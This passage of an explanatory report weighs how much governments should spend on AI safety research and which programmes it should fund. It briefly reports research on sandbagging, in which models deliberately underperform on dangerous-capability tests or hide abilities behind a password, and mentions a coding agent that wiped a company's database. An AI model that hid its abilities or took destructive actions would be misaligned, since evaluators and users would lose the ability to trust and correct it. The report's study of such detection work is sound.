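No spending is justified when the risk is small, when spending does little to reduce it, or when the risk is moderate and spending is fairly ineffective. The justified amount can rise suddenly from zero as the risk grows. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the justified amount in the corrected model is zero until the risk reaches about 7.3%, but 7.2% of GDP a year at a risk of 10%. The justified amount can also be lower when spending is very effective, because less is needed.

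After the correction, Jones's main conclusion no longer holds for the risks of 0% to 2% that he simulates, though it may still hold for people who think the danger is greater. With ξ at 50%, spending 1% of GDP a year becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.6%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. However, he gives no time limit for those estimates, and his model uses the risk over roughly the next decade.

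Concern for future generations also affects the corrected result more than the original. Jones considers a modest form of this concern, in which people today give weight to one future population the size of their own. This triples the value of survival and raises his baseline estimate of justified spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the corrected model, it raises the estimate from zero to about 2.7%. Someone who accepts a 1% risk and Jones's other assumptions therefore needs to care about future people to justify large spending, whereas Jones set out to show that large spending is justified even without such concern.

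### What counts as spending

In Jones's model, x is anything people give up to make extinction less likely. It could include not only research but also guards at data centres, vaccine stockpiles or a delay in releasing a powerful model. In the Covid comparison, the 4% was lost output rather than spending on virologists.

This makes the percentages a poor guide to the size of a research programme. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, around 160 times what the philanthropists listed earlier may give to AI safety in 2026. Even someone who accepts Jones's original conclusion could think that most of that sum should go to security or slower development. In Gan's model of racing companies, slowing down reduced the danger far more than extra research did.

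Slowing AI development would also lead to deaths, however, if it delayed new medicines. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk from AI if it also helped them live longer. His spending model leaves out the effect of a delay because it assumes that AI development goes ahead and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer.

The model also has no government, companies or taxpayers, because one person chooses for everyone, so it can't show whether AI developers or the public should pay. Jones thinks that leaving the matter to AI companies would almost certainly be wasteful, because their actions affect so many other people. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. The cost of such a tax would fall mainly on the companies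 that build AI and their customers.

### How little would a programme have to achieve?

A government can use break-even analysis to assess a particular research programme without knowing the best level of spending for the whole country. It takes the programme's cost as fixed and calculates the smallest benefit that would repay it.

Suppose the US government is considering a $10 billion programme of AI safety research. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme breaks even by saving 1,000 lives on average. The United States has about 340 million people, so lowering the chance of a disaster that kills all of them by one in 340,000 would be enough. The programme would also break even if it had a 10% chance of preventing an accident that would otherwise kill 10,000 people.

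The programme would miss this target under Jones's baseline assumptions, even though it looks very easy. Removing half of a 1% risk would save 1.7 million American lives on average. On Jones's curve, the first $10 billion removes only about 0.024% of that removable half, saving roughly 400 lives. The programme needs to remove about 0.06% to break even.

Jones's curve probably isn't reliable for sums this small, however. He bases it on what spending an entire year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would achieve, and its shape makes the first dollar only slightly more useful than the average one. The difference is usually larger in research, because the first $10 billion can go to the best ideas and the most capable people, while the last trillion would have to go to projects that nobody would otherwise consider. If the first $10 billion removed 0.1% of the removable risk, it would save about 1,700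 lives and easily repay its cost. A $10 billion research programme could therefore be worthwhile even if spending 1% of GDP is not.

Almost any programme can pass a break-even analysis when the possible disaster is large enough. Nobody can measure a change of one in 340,000 in the chance of extinction, so supporters can always claim that a programme achieves it. A programme could also increase the risk by the same amount, for example if its results helped companies build more capable models sooner. Break-even analysis is more useful for harms that are frequent enough to measure.

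### Ordinary accidents

Safety research can be worthwhile even if AI doesn't threaten everyone's life. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, looks at a future in which AI causes frequent accidents that fall well short of a global catastrophe. His examples from recent news include a coding agent that wiped a company's database and AI tools that disrupted online services.

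Jackson builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. The parts of such a system can fail together in ways its designers didn't foresee, and the failure spreads before anyone understands it. Many companies want to put AI agents into systems that already have these features, so Jackson thinks governments should expect accidents even if developers are careful.

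He describes four possible futures. All of them assume that AI brings large benefits, and they differ in how much of those benefits accidents, misuse and social disruption use up:

1. **Large net benefit:** Accidents are mostly small and local, and they rarely spread from one company to another.
2. **Small net benefit:** Accidents are bigger or more frequent, and their total cost comes close to AI's benefits.
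3. **Small net cost:** Major disruption is fairly common and spreads through whole industries or countries, so the costs slightly exceed the benefits.
4. **Large net cost:** The damage is close to catastrophic and far exceeds the benefits.

Jackson then compares a country that develops advanced AI first with one that gets it later but has 5% lower accident costs. In the second and third futures, the more careful country eventually comes out ahead.

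He gives no amounts for the benefits or costs, but some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year:

| Future | Accident costs | Net benefit | Net benefit with costs 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 103 | −3 | about 2 |
| 4 | 200 | −100 | −90 |

In the second future, a country that starts three years late but gains 14.5 a year instead of 10 overtakes the leader just before the leader's tenth year. In the first future, catching up would take more than 500 years. A small reduction in accident costs therefore matters most when those costs are nearly as large as the benefits.

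The same numbers can be used to estimate when safety spending would break even. If 100 stands for $1 trillion a year, a 5% reduction in accident costs saves $5 billion a year in the first future and $45 billion in the second. A $10 billion programme that achieved this reduction would pay for itself in two years in the first future and in less than three months in the second.

These futures are illustrations, and Jackson doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He thinks the first is probably the best the world can hope for, because the accidents known when he wrote in July 2026 had done fairly little damage. They had also mostly harmed the people or organisations that caused them. This weakens the case for public money, since a company that loses its own database has a strong reason to prevent another loss. The case is stronger in the other three futures, where accidents increasingly hurt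 people who had no part in causing them.

A country can also lose some of AI's benefits if accidents turn the public against the technology. Matheny, a witness from RAND, told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that a major AI accident could lead the United States to lose its lead in AI. He compared this to how nuclear accidents made people less willing to accept nuclear power.

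Better research is only one way to lower these costs, and it may not be the cheapest. Jackson focuses mainly on resilience, the ability to contain an accident and recover from it. A company that keeps good backups can survive a coding agent's mistake without any advance in alignment. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many companies could probably reduce their losses with existing methods.

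RAND paid for Jackson's work partly with gifts from donors who also fund AI safety, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

### Does anyone know what works?

These calculations all depend on how much safety a given sum can buy, which nobody has measured. Jones tries values of ξ from 0 to 99%, which covers nearly every possibility. Researchers also disagree about where to start. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue helps hold back research on AI reliability and security.

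This uncertainty is a good reason not to commit $290 billion a year, but a weaker argument against a smaller programme. A government could divide $100 million among 20 approaches, drop the 15 that made little progress and give more to the other five. The first round of grants would be worthwhile partly because the funder would learn from it. Jones's model leaves out this kind of learning because it fixes the effectiveness of spending from the start.

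A funder can also pay only for results by offering a prize. A prize for a reliable way to detect models that hide their abilities, for example, would cost almost nothing if nobody found one. But the funder needs a trustworthy test to decide who has won, and for many problems in AI safety, that test is what researchers are trying to develop. A prize also does little for researchers who need money before they can begin.

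Governments could also fund work that would be useful even if the worst fears prove wrong. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends this approach for policies on AI systems that carry out AI research. Protecting a company's models from theft, for example, has some value even if those models never become dangerous. But companies have more reason to pay for such work themselves, so a government that favours it may fund projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

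### Can the field absorb the money?

Money can't buy research if there aren't enough people to do it. The field has about 600 full-time technical staff, by the estimate given earlier. If each costs $500,000 a year, including salary and computing, the whole field costs $300 million a year. At that rate, a $10 billion programme spread over five years would pay for 4,000 researchers, nearly seven times the current number, and 1% of US GDP would pay for about 580,000.

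If the number of technical staff kept doubling every three years, as it did up to 2025, it would reach 4,000 in about eight years. A government that tried to spend the money sooner would partly be bidding for the same people. Salaries would rise, and some researchers would move from companies or charities to public projects, but the total amount of research would grow much less than the budget.

A university can hire good programmers and teach them AI safety, but they need experienced supervisors, who take years to train. Many people are interested in the field. More than 3,700 applied for places on a policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But they applied to do policy work, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people could lead a technical project.

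Safety researchers can spend more on computing power without hiring many new staff. A team of ten that can afford only small experiments might learn much more with a hundred times the budget. AI systems may also take over some of the work. Anthropic already claims that Claude leads about a quarter of the work of building its next models. If AI can do safety research equally well, the shortage of people will matter less and the cost of computing will matter more. Someone still has to check the results, though, and that is hardest when the research is about whether an AI system can be trusted.

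The philanthropic funders listed earlier expect their giving to more than triple in 2026, which would test how much money the field can use well. If good projects still go unfunded after that, the case for a large public programme will be stronger. If the funders struggle to find enough good projects, a government would do better to start with training and shared computing and make large research grants later.

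### What else could the money do?

A programme that passes a break-even test may still be a poor choice, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. If a vaccination programme could save a life for every $1 million, $10 billion would save 10,000 people. The AI programme would have to save 10,000 lives on average to match it, ten times the number it needs to break even.

Jones notes that his method would work equally well for other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and climate change. That is a strength, but if each calculation justified spending several percent of GDP, a government that accepted them all would soon run out of money. A government therefore has to compare what the next billion dollars would achieve against each threat. For AI, that means judging particular projects as well as the size of the danger.

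## What should publicly funded safety research cover?

A government choosing between safety projects can start by sorting them by scale. Some projects test one AI system in one job, such as a tool that warns hospital staff about sick patients. Others develop methods that work on many systems, or build defences that protect people whichever AI model an attacker uses. The broadest projects study what AI does to the whole economy. A regulator can make the owner of a single product pay to test it, but the labour market has no owner who can be made to pay for research on it. The case for public money is therefore often stronger for larger-scale research, although it is also harder to do well.

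### One system in one job

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors can treat it better if they catch it early. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, supplied a tool that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the tool's warnings during 38,455 stays at their own hospital with what happened to the patients.

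Epic's sepsis warning tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It gave warnings in 6,971 hospital stays, and in about seven-eighths of them the patient didn't have sepsis. Its accuracy was well below what Epic had reported.

This test needed patient records and researchers willing to publish unfavorable results, but no new science. Epic could have paid for it but had little to gain from a poor result. Every hospital that used the tool would have benefited from the answer, but each could wait for another to run the test. A regulator can solve much of this problem without a research budget by making manufacturers pay for an independent test before they sell a product. Drug companies already pay for trials of their own medicines.

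Public research money is more useful when it funds work that applies to many products. A government could fund a protected set of patient records on which every sepsis tool must be shown to work, or research on whether a tool that works in one hospital will work in another. Similarly, a carmaker should pay to test its own driving system, but a public library of rare road situations would help test every carmaker's system.

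### Methods that serve many systems

Hospital records eventually show which warnings were right, but testers have no comparable records to check their judgments about whether a language model could help someone build a weapon. A model might even do badly on the test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models, when told to, could do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering harmless questions normally. They also trained models to hide an ability until the user gave a password. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe.

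Testers now need a way to catch sandbagging. Specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues suggested exercises in which one team builds a model with a hidden ability and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows what it hid, the exercise can measure how often a detection method works. One concern was that researchers may find only the abilities they already suspect.

Companies have mixed incentives to pay for this. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to meet a regulator's standards, so it may not look very hard for hidden abilities. A reliable detection method would also be easy for rivals to copy, like the £10m method in the earlier example of six companies. Anthropic has done some work on the problem anyway. Philanthropists have paid for some of the rest, and a training programme for new safety researchers supported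 van der Weij's study.

The case for publicly funding interpretability as a whole is weaker, because companies already employ many of its researchers. But a company that claims to have found the cause of its model's behaviour has an interest in being believed. Public funders could pay outsiders to check such claims, if developers gave them enough access.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, has few private customers. Engineers already use it for some safety-critical software, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot, partly because nobody can write a precise specification of "don't help anyone do harm". Research on formal verification is slow and uncertain, so companies tend to underfund it. ARIA already gives grants for it.

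### What specialists would fund first

O'Brien and colleagues' survey is the most detailed attempt to rank these methods. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they asked specialists about 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

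- **Importance:** Solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** Spending about $10 million more on the area over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. For example, work on finding hidden abilities averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, so its score was 18.6. The table shows some of the 76 areas that received enough ratings, with the number of raters in brackets.

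| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
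| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.8 |
| 60 | Mapping the parts of a model that produce its behaviour | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.9 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.7 |

Practical work on testing and monitoring ranked high, while machine learning theory ranked low. All the areas on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30, although few people work on them.

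Tractability depends on the size of the budget, so a government shouldn't simply fund the highest-ranked areas first. Respondents thought that controlling access to models, protecting models from theft and securing the software that developers rely on were all very important, but that $10 million wouldn't achieve much in any of these areas. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this security work. A government can afford them more easily than most donors, though AI companies also have good reason to protect their own models.

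The score also doesn't measure how much safety each dollar buys. Importance describes the benefit of completely solving an area's main problems, while tractability requires only noticeable progress. An area could score highly on both even if spending $10 million on it would barely reduce the danger.

The order of the top few areas means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 2, it would have fallen to joint eighth place.

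The sample may also be biased. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had published important work in each area, then encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. Many may have rated their own field, but nobody can check because the answers were anonymous. Of the 43 respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and only one worked mainly for a government.

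Areas that many people rated and largely agreed on are more informative. Finding hidden abilities had the most raters and the least disagreement of any area. Raters also agreed strongly about monitoring agents and improving the methods behind evaluations. They disagreed most about building AI systems that people can verify, so an average score for that field is of little use to a funder. Funding a few competing projects there might be better than funding either a large programme or none.

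The survey covers only part of what a government might fund. It left out policy and social research by design, so it didn't compare evaluations with research on jobs. The researchers also dropped 29 areas that received too few ratings, which reflects who replied more than how much the work matters. These included all the areas on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as robotics and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power.

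### Defences around AI

Defences work even when an AI developer is careless, because they don't need the developer's cooperation. A vaccine can protect people from a virus no matter which AI model helped create it, or whether any did. The same is true of fixing a flaw in hospital software.

Britain put much more money into defences in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The other £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and vaccines against the most worrying pathogens. It also announced £130 million for cyber defence, including £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre and £25 million for a fund to support British companies.

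The lab will be an independent non-profit. *Great Britain*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's paper on the lab, lists two initial tasks for the lab: detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments.

One research question is whether an outbreak of an unknown virus can be spotted before doctors notice it. Researchers can sequence the genetic material in sewage every few days and look for unfamiliar sequences that keep becoming more common. AI might help pick out the dangerous sequences from the huge number that come from harmless microbes. To test such a system, researchers could add a simulated outbreak to old data and measure how soon the system detects it and how many false alarms it raises.

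Others seem unlikely to pay for this. Drug companies will develop a treatment if they expect to sell it, but they can't charge everyone who escapes an epidemic because of an early warning. Philanthropists fund biosecurity, and the government hopes they will contribute to the lab, but protecting the public from disease has long been a job for the state.

OpenAI has also promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits and technical support. Credits are less flexible than cash because the lab can't buy equipment with them, and providing them may cost the companies much less than their stated value. The lab could also come to depend on the companies' models, which would be awkward if its research found that those models had made biological attacks easier. Public money for salaries and equipment gives the lab some protection against this.

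The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Eastern Eye describes the kind of flaw the centre might deal with. Shortly before the announcement, the UK government took some websites offline as a precaution because researchers had discovered a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. There were no reports of successful attacks using the flaw.

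PHP is free, so millions of website owners gain when someone finds and fixes a flaw in it, but none of them has much reason to pay for the whole search. A research team could test how well AI tools find flaws by giving them old versions of programs whose flaws are already known, then counting how many flaws each tool found and how many of its warnings were wrong. The team would also have to keep any new flaws secret until someone had fixed them, because criminals could exploit them.

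Much of the centre's work may not be research. Scanning a power company's computers every day is a security service, like the safety monitoring OpenAI runs on its own models. This service could prevent more harm than a research grant of the same size, but a government that counts all £70 million as safety research would overstate its spending on new knowledge.

The same caution applies to the lab. Faster vaccine development is also ordinary medical research, so a medical research agency might have funded part of it anyway. Neither organisation has had time to produce results, and Eastern Eye noted that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

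### Effects on the whole economy

Some harms can occur even if every AI system works as its developer intended. A company might use a reliable model to replace its junior staff. Banks that all use the same model might sell the same assets at the same time. A few companies might gain so much wealth and influence that voters and governments can no longer hold them to account.

AISI began funding research on wider effects like these in 2024 under the name "systemic safety". AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explains that AI risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as the model itself. Grants Online Local's *UK Government Announces £8.5 Million in Funding for AI Safety Research* gives the example of fake images. A project might look for ways to stop them spreading on social media platforms instead of stopping models from producing them. Researchers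 could show some users a warning label and measure how much less often they shared the images. The platform could pay for the experiment, but it might not want to publish a finding that its design was at fault.

The programme has been small, worth £8.5 million in total according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Of this, £4 million was for a first phase of about 20 projects, each of which could receive up to £200,000. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for a technical safety researcher, the maximum grant would pay for only about six months of one person's work, though many university researchers cost less.

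The first grants were due to start in February 2025. Cummings (2026), in *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*, reported that AISI had awarded all 20, on subjects such as misinformation and the protection of critical infrastructure, and still planned larger awards. It is much harder to establish what the projects discovered. Small exploratory grants like these are useful only if someone publishes the results and pays for the next stage.

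Research on jobs has since become a separate and larger effort. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced a new AI Economics Institute in March 2026. In October her successor, John Healey, promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports an extra £23 million for the institute, although it misprints pounds as euros. The £23 million may be the same £10 million a year added up over more than two years.

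The institute's central questions include whether companies that adopt AI hire fewer people. AI developers can see how customers use their models, but only tax authorities have the records of those customers' jobs and wages. The institute wants to link the two kinds of record, according to HeadTopics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*, an aggregator's version of a press report. Researchers could then compare how employment changed at companies that adopted AI with how it changed at similar companies that didn't.

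Linked records alone wouldn't settle the question. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same year, which would make AI look good for jobs. A struggling company that would have dismissed people anyway may adopt AI to cut costs. Researchers need to find companies that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their success, such as a supplier offering the tool in one region first.

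So far the institute has produced plans and partnerships more than findings. Its chair, the Nobel prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, said that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't refused any of the institute's requests for data. In its June prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) acknowledged that evidence of AI's effects on companies and the wider economy was still limited. It would be unfair to expect much more so soon.

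America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, had already called for similar research by an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Department of Labor. The hub would publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of disruption, working with the agencies that collect official statistics. Those agencies would also use their existing surveys to study how AI affects hiring and wages.

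The plan gave the hub no budget or deadline, and it isn't clear what the hub has produced. Universities have continued to study the question without it. An October 2026 analysis by Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This doesn't rule out losses in particular occupations, and clear overall effects may still appear later. A public programme would be most useful if it repeated the same measurements for years, because researchers can't later recover data that nobody recorded.

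To study failures that spread between financial companies, researchers can build a simulated market, give many of the simulated traders the same AI model, and introduce bad news to see whether they all sell at once. They can then repeat the test with a mixture of models. A bank has reason to test its own trading system, but it can't see its rivals' systems or require those rivals to take part. A central bank or financial regulator can obtain much of the information about these systems, so it is well placed to fund this research.

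Researchers can study concentration of power by measuring how much computing power or revenue a few companies control, and by checking whether customers can switch to a competitor. This is the most awkward subject for any funder. A leading AI company has little reason to pay for research that might recommend breaking it up, and ministers have a conflict of interest because AI could also give a government more power over its citizens. An independent research council would be a better funder than a department that buys or promotes AI.

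### How broad should the budget be?

The case against including research on jobs and markets in a safety budget is that it would take money from problems that only safety specialists work on. Economists have long studied new technologies, and statistical agencies and universities already pay for much of that work. If a survey of office workers counts as "AI safety", a government could announce a large safety programme without funding any research on whether people can control advanced AI. A broad programme may also split its money into grants too small to achieve much, which might be true of AISI's £200,000 awards.

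Public bodies have already narrowed their work somewhat. When ministers renamed AISI in 2025, they said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. But they kept a chapter on jobs, so even a fairly narrow view of AI risk can include effects on the labour market.

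Those effects could easily be large enough to count as severe harm. Britain has about 34 million workers. If AI cost 1% of them a year's wages of £30,000 each, they would lose about £10 billion (nearly $14 billion), which is above the $10 billion threshold in the expert survey. The comparison isn't exact, because employers and customers would gain some of what the workers lost, but that wouldn't help the people who lost their jobs unless someone compensated them.

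Supporters of a broad budget argue that no single developer will study these effects properly. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly argued that no company can deal with new biological threats or very rapid economic change alone.

The claim that developers won't study the economy is wrong if taken literally. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes an OpenAI programme to support outside research on workers and companies, and Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, far more than £10 million a year. Developers' money could pay for a great deal of good economic research, but it can't give researchers access to everyone's tax records. A company also decides which of its own data to release,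 and the usage figures AI companies publish generally leave out business accounts.

This suggests that governments should pay to collect and link records that companies can't obtain, and give independent researchers secure access to them. They have less reason to pay for another general study of AI and productivity that a developer or university would fund anyway. The data can cost little compared with the decisions that depend on it. If a government spent £1 billion a year on helping people who had lost their jobs, £10 million of research would pay for itself if it made that help 1% more effective.

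The dilution objection is more convincing when fields compete for the same grants. An economist who studies wages probably wouldn't otherwise work on alignment, so employing one does little to worsen the shortage of technical safety researchers. But if the money comes from a fixed safety budget, less is left for technical research. Britain has partly avoided this problem by giving AISI and the AI Economics Institute separate budgets and jobs. Other governments could do the same and report the two amounts separately, so that an increase in one couldn't hide a cut in the other.

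Separate budgets work less well for subjects that belong to both fields, such as unstable networks of AI agents. Engineers understand how AI agents might fail together, and economists understand how a failure at one bank spreads to others. Technical specialists in the 2025 survey ranked work on these networks 18th out of 76 areas. A joint fund would make more sense for this work, because a safety institute and a central bank could each assume that the other was paying for it.

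## What have government research grants paid for?

Governments pay for much outside research through grants. Unlike sellers in an ordinary purchase, researchers with a grant promise only a serious attempt, and the funder accepts that some projects will fail. American agencies began giving grants for research on trustworthy AI well before ChatGPT, and Britain has started two sizeable grant programmes since 2024.

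### From the call to the final report

The Alignment Project is an international fund for alignment research, led by AISI. Its first round, in 2025, is a good example of how a grant programme works. The steps below come from AISI's *How to apply*:

1. AISI opened applications on 30 July to researchers anywhere in the world and published its research priorities.
2. Applicants had six weeks to send a short proposal.
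3. AISI made a shortlist by judging each proposal's relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team could deliver it.
4. Each shortlisted applicant spent about four weeks improving the proposal with a researcher whom AISI assigned.
5. A panel that didn't include those researchers assessed the final versions.
6. The winners signed a funding agreement. The fund pays them monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones, and they submit a final report at the end.

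Paying in arrears protects taxpayers, because AISI can stop paying for a project that stalls. It is harder on a small team, which has to find its first month's salaries elsewhere, although AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. Teams also can't spend the money on training or long-term equipment, so it suits an established research group better than a new one.

Under the terms in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the recipient owns whatever the project produces. The fund gets a free worldwide licence to use the results and can extend that licence to others. If a university invents a test for hidden abilities, it can sell the test, but the fund could let other governments use it for free.

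This only partly solves the spillover problem, because a licence to use a method doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. AISI decides on publication limits case by case. Companies can also apply, but they may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and investors may want to keep a valuable result secret.

### DARPA's early programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, usually gives several teams a common target and a few years to reach it, then tests what they have built. Its clearest success came in the 2010s from HACMS, a programme that wasn't about AI. HACMS researchers rewrote key software for a small drone and an unmanned helicopter, and proved mathematically that the code had certain security properties. DARPA then gave professional hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, but they couldn't break out of it to disrupt the flight controls.

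From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme paid eleven teams to build systems that could explain their decisions. Such a system might identify a bird in a photograph and point out the wing markings it had relied on. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations. But the explanations made little difference to people's performance when the task was easy, and some took so much effort to follow that they hindered their work. They helped most when the AI was wrong.

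The teams worked mainly with much simpler systems than today's language models. Users can also be satisfied with a false explanation, so a study of user satisfaction can't show whether the system made its decision the way the explanation describes. Interpretability researchers try to answer that question.

Another DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, dealt with machines that learn, such as driverless vehicles. One team worked on an aircraft that steered along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network, a type of AI system that learns from examples. Engineers can't test such a system on every image its camera might record, so the team added simpler monitors that checked for trouble and could switch to a safe backup. In a demonstration, this kept the aircraft safe even when the neural network had faults.

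DARPA's GARD programme worked on defences against deceptive inputs, such as a printed pattern that makes a camera system misidentify a car. Researchers had proposed many defences but often tested them only against weak attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference and broke six completely and a seventh partly. GARD's teams therefore produced shared software for testing different defences against the same strong attacks. They also released more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool AI systems.

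A shared test like this is a public good, so it makes sense for a government to fund it. But attackers can still trick AI systems with hidden instructions, and a test built for image recognition may not work for an AI assistant that reads email.

### What share of science funding goes to trustworthy AI?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds mostly university research. In 2023 it started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme co-funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy could use the NSF's expert review system, and the NSF got extra money for a subject it had funded only lightly.

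The call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better general performance. For example, a more accurate image classifier makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but companies already have strong reasons to build one. The rule is a simple way to keep a safety budget from funding ordinary product development, though reviewers still have to judge what counts as a side effect.

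The NSF also funds AI safety research outside the programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in the title. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists tried to estimate this other spending in *Trust Issues*. They searched the awards of the NSF's computer science directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded the grants that weren't about AI, and sorted the others by their main purpose.

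| Main purpose | Share of the directorate's AI funding |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% a year |
| Interpretability | About 2% a year |
| Fairness | About 2% a year |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four together | Usually 10% to 15% a year |

Including grants with trustworthiness as a secondary aim raises the share to about 18%. The total showed no clear trend over the five years, although government strategy documents increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI.

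The figures are rough, as FAS acknowledges. If 50 of a year's 100 sampled grants were about AI and all were the same size, a single grant would make up 2% of the AI money. The five-year averages are therefore more reliable than any one year's figure. The summary's privacy figures, a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, also differ from those elsewhere in the analysis. Sorting the grants took judgement, and an abstract may not mention everything a project will do.

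Even so, the analysis suggests that ordinary grants fund more trustworthy AI research than special programmes do. The NSF spent nearly $800 million a year on AI research, of which about $20 million went to programmes dedicated to trustworthiness. If trustworthy AI received the same share of all NSF AI funding as it did in the computer science directorate, it would have received $80 million to $120 million a year. A funding table that lists only named safety programmes would leave out most of this money.

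But much of this work has little to do with the most advanced models. "Robustness" includes helping an image classifier cope with unfamiliar pictures, which is useful but won't show whether a language model is hiding its abilities. The data also end in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, so they don't cover what the NSF funds now.

### What the Alignment Project bought

The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. That category is much narrower than the one covered by the philanthropic totals given earlier, but the comparison suggests that a single public fund was large enough to make a difference to alignment research. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy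 was its main funder.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Awards generally range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

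About 7% of applicants succeeded. This is some evidence that the field could use more money, but it doesn't show how many of the other 740 proposals were good. The 41 proposals that were shortlisted but rejected are better evidence, because AISI had already judged them promising. Funding all of them at the average award would have cost about £18 million more.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. LawZero wants the system mainly to assess whether statements are true, whereas most AI developers are building agents, which pursue goals and act on a user's behalf. One part of the system tracks where information came from and how far to trust it, so that a forum post isn't treated like a laboratory result. Another part proposes explanations, and a separate verifier checks them. These two parts communicate in ordinary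 language so that people can follow the argument.

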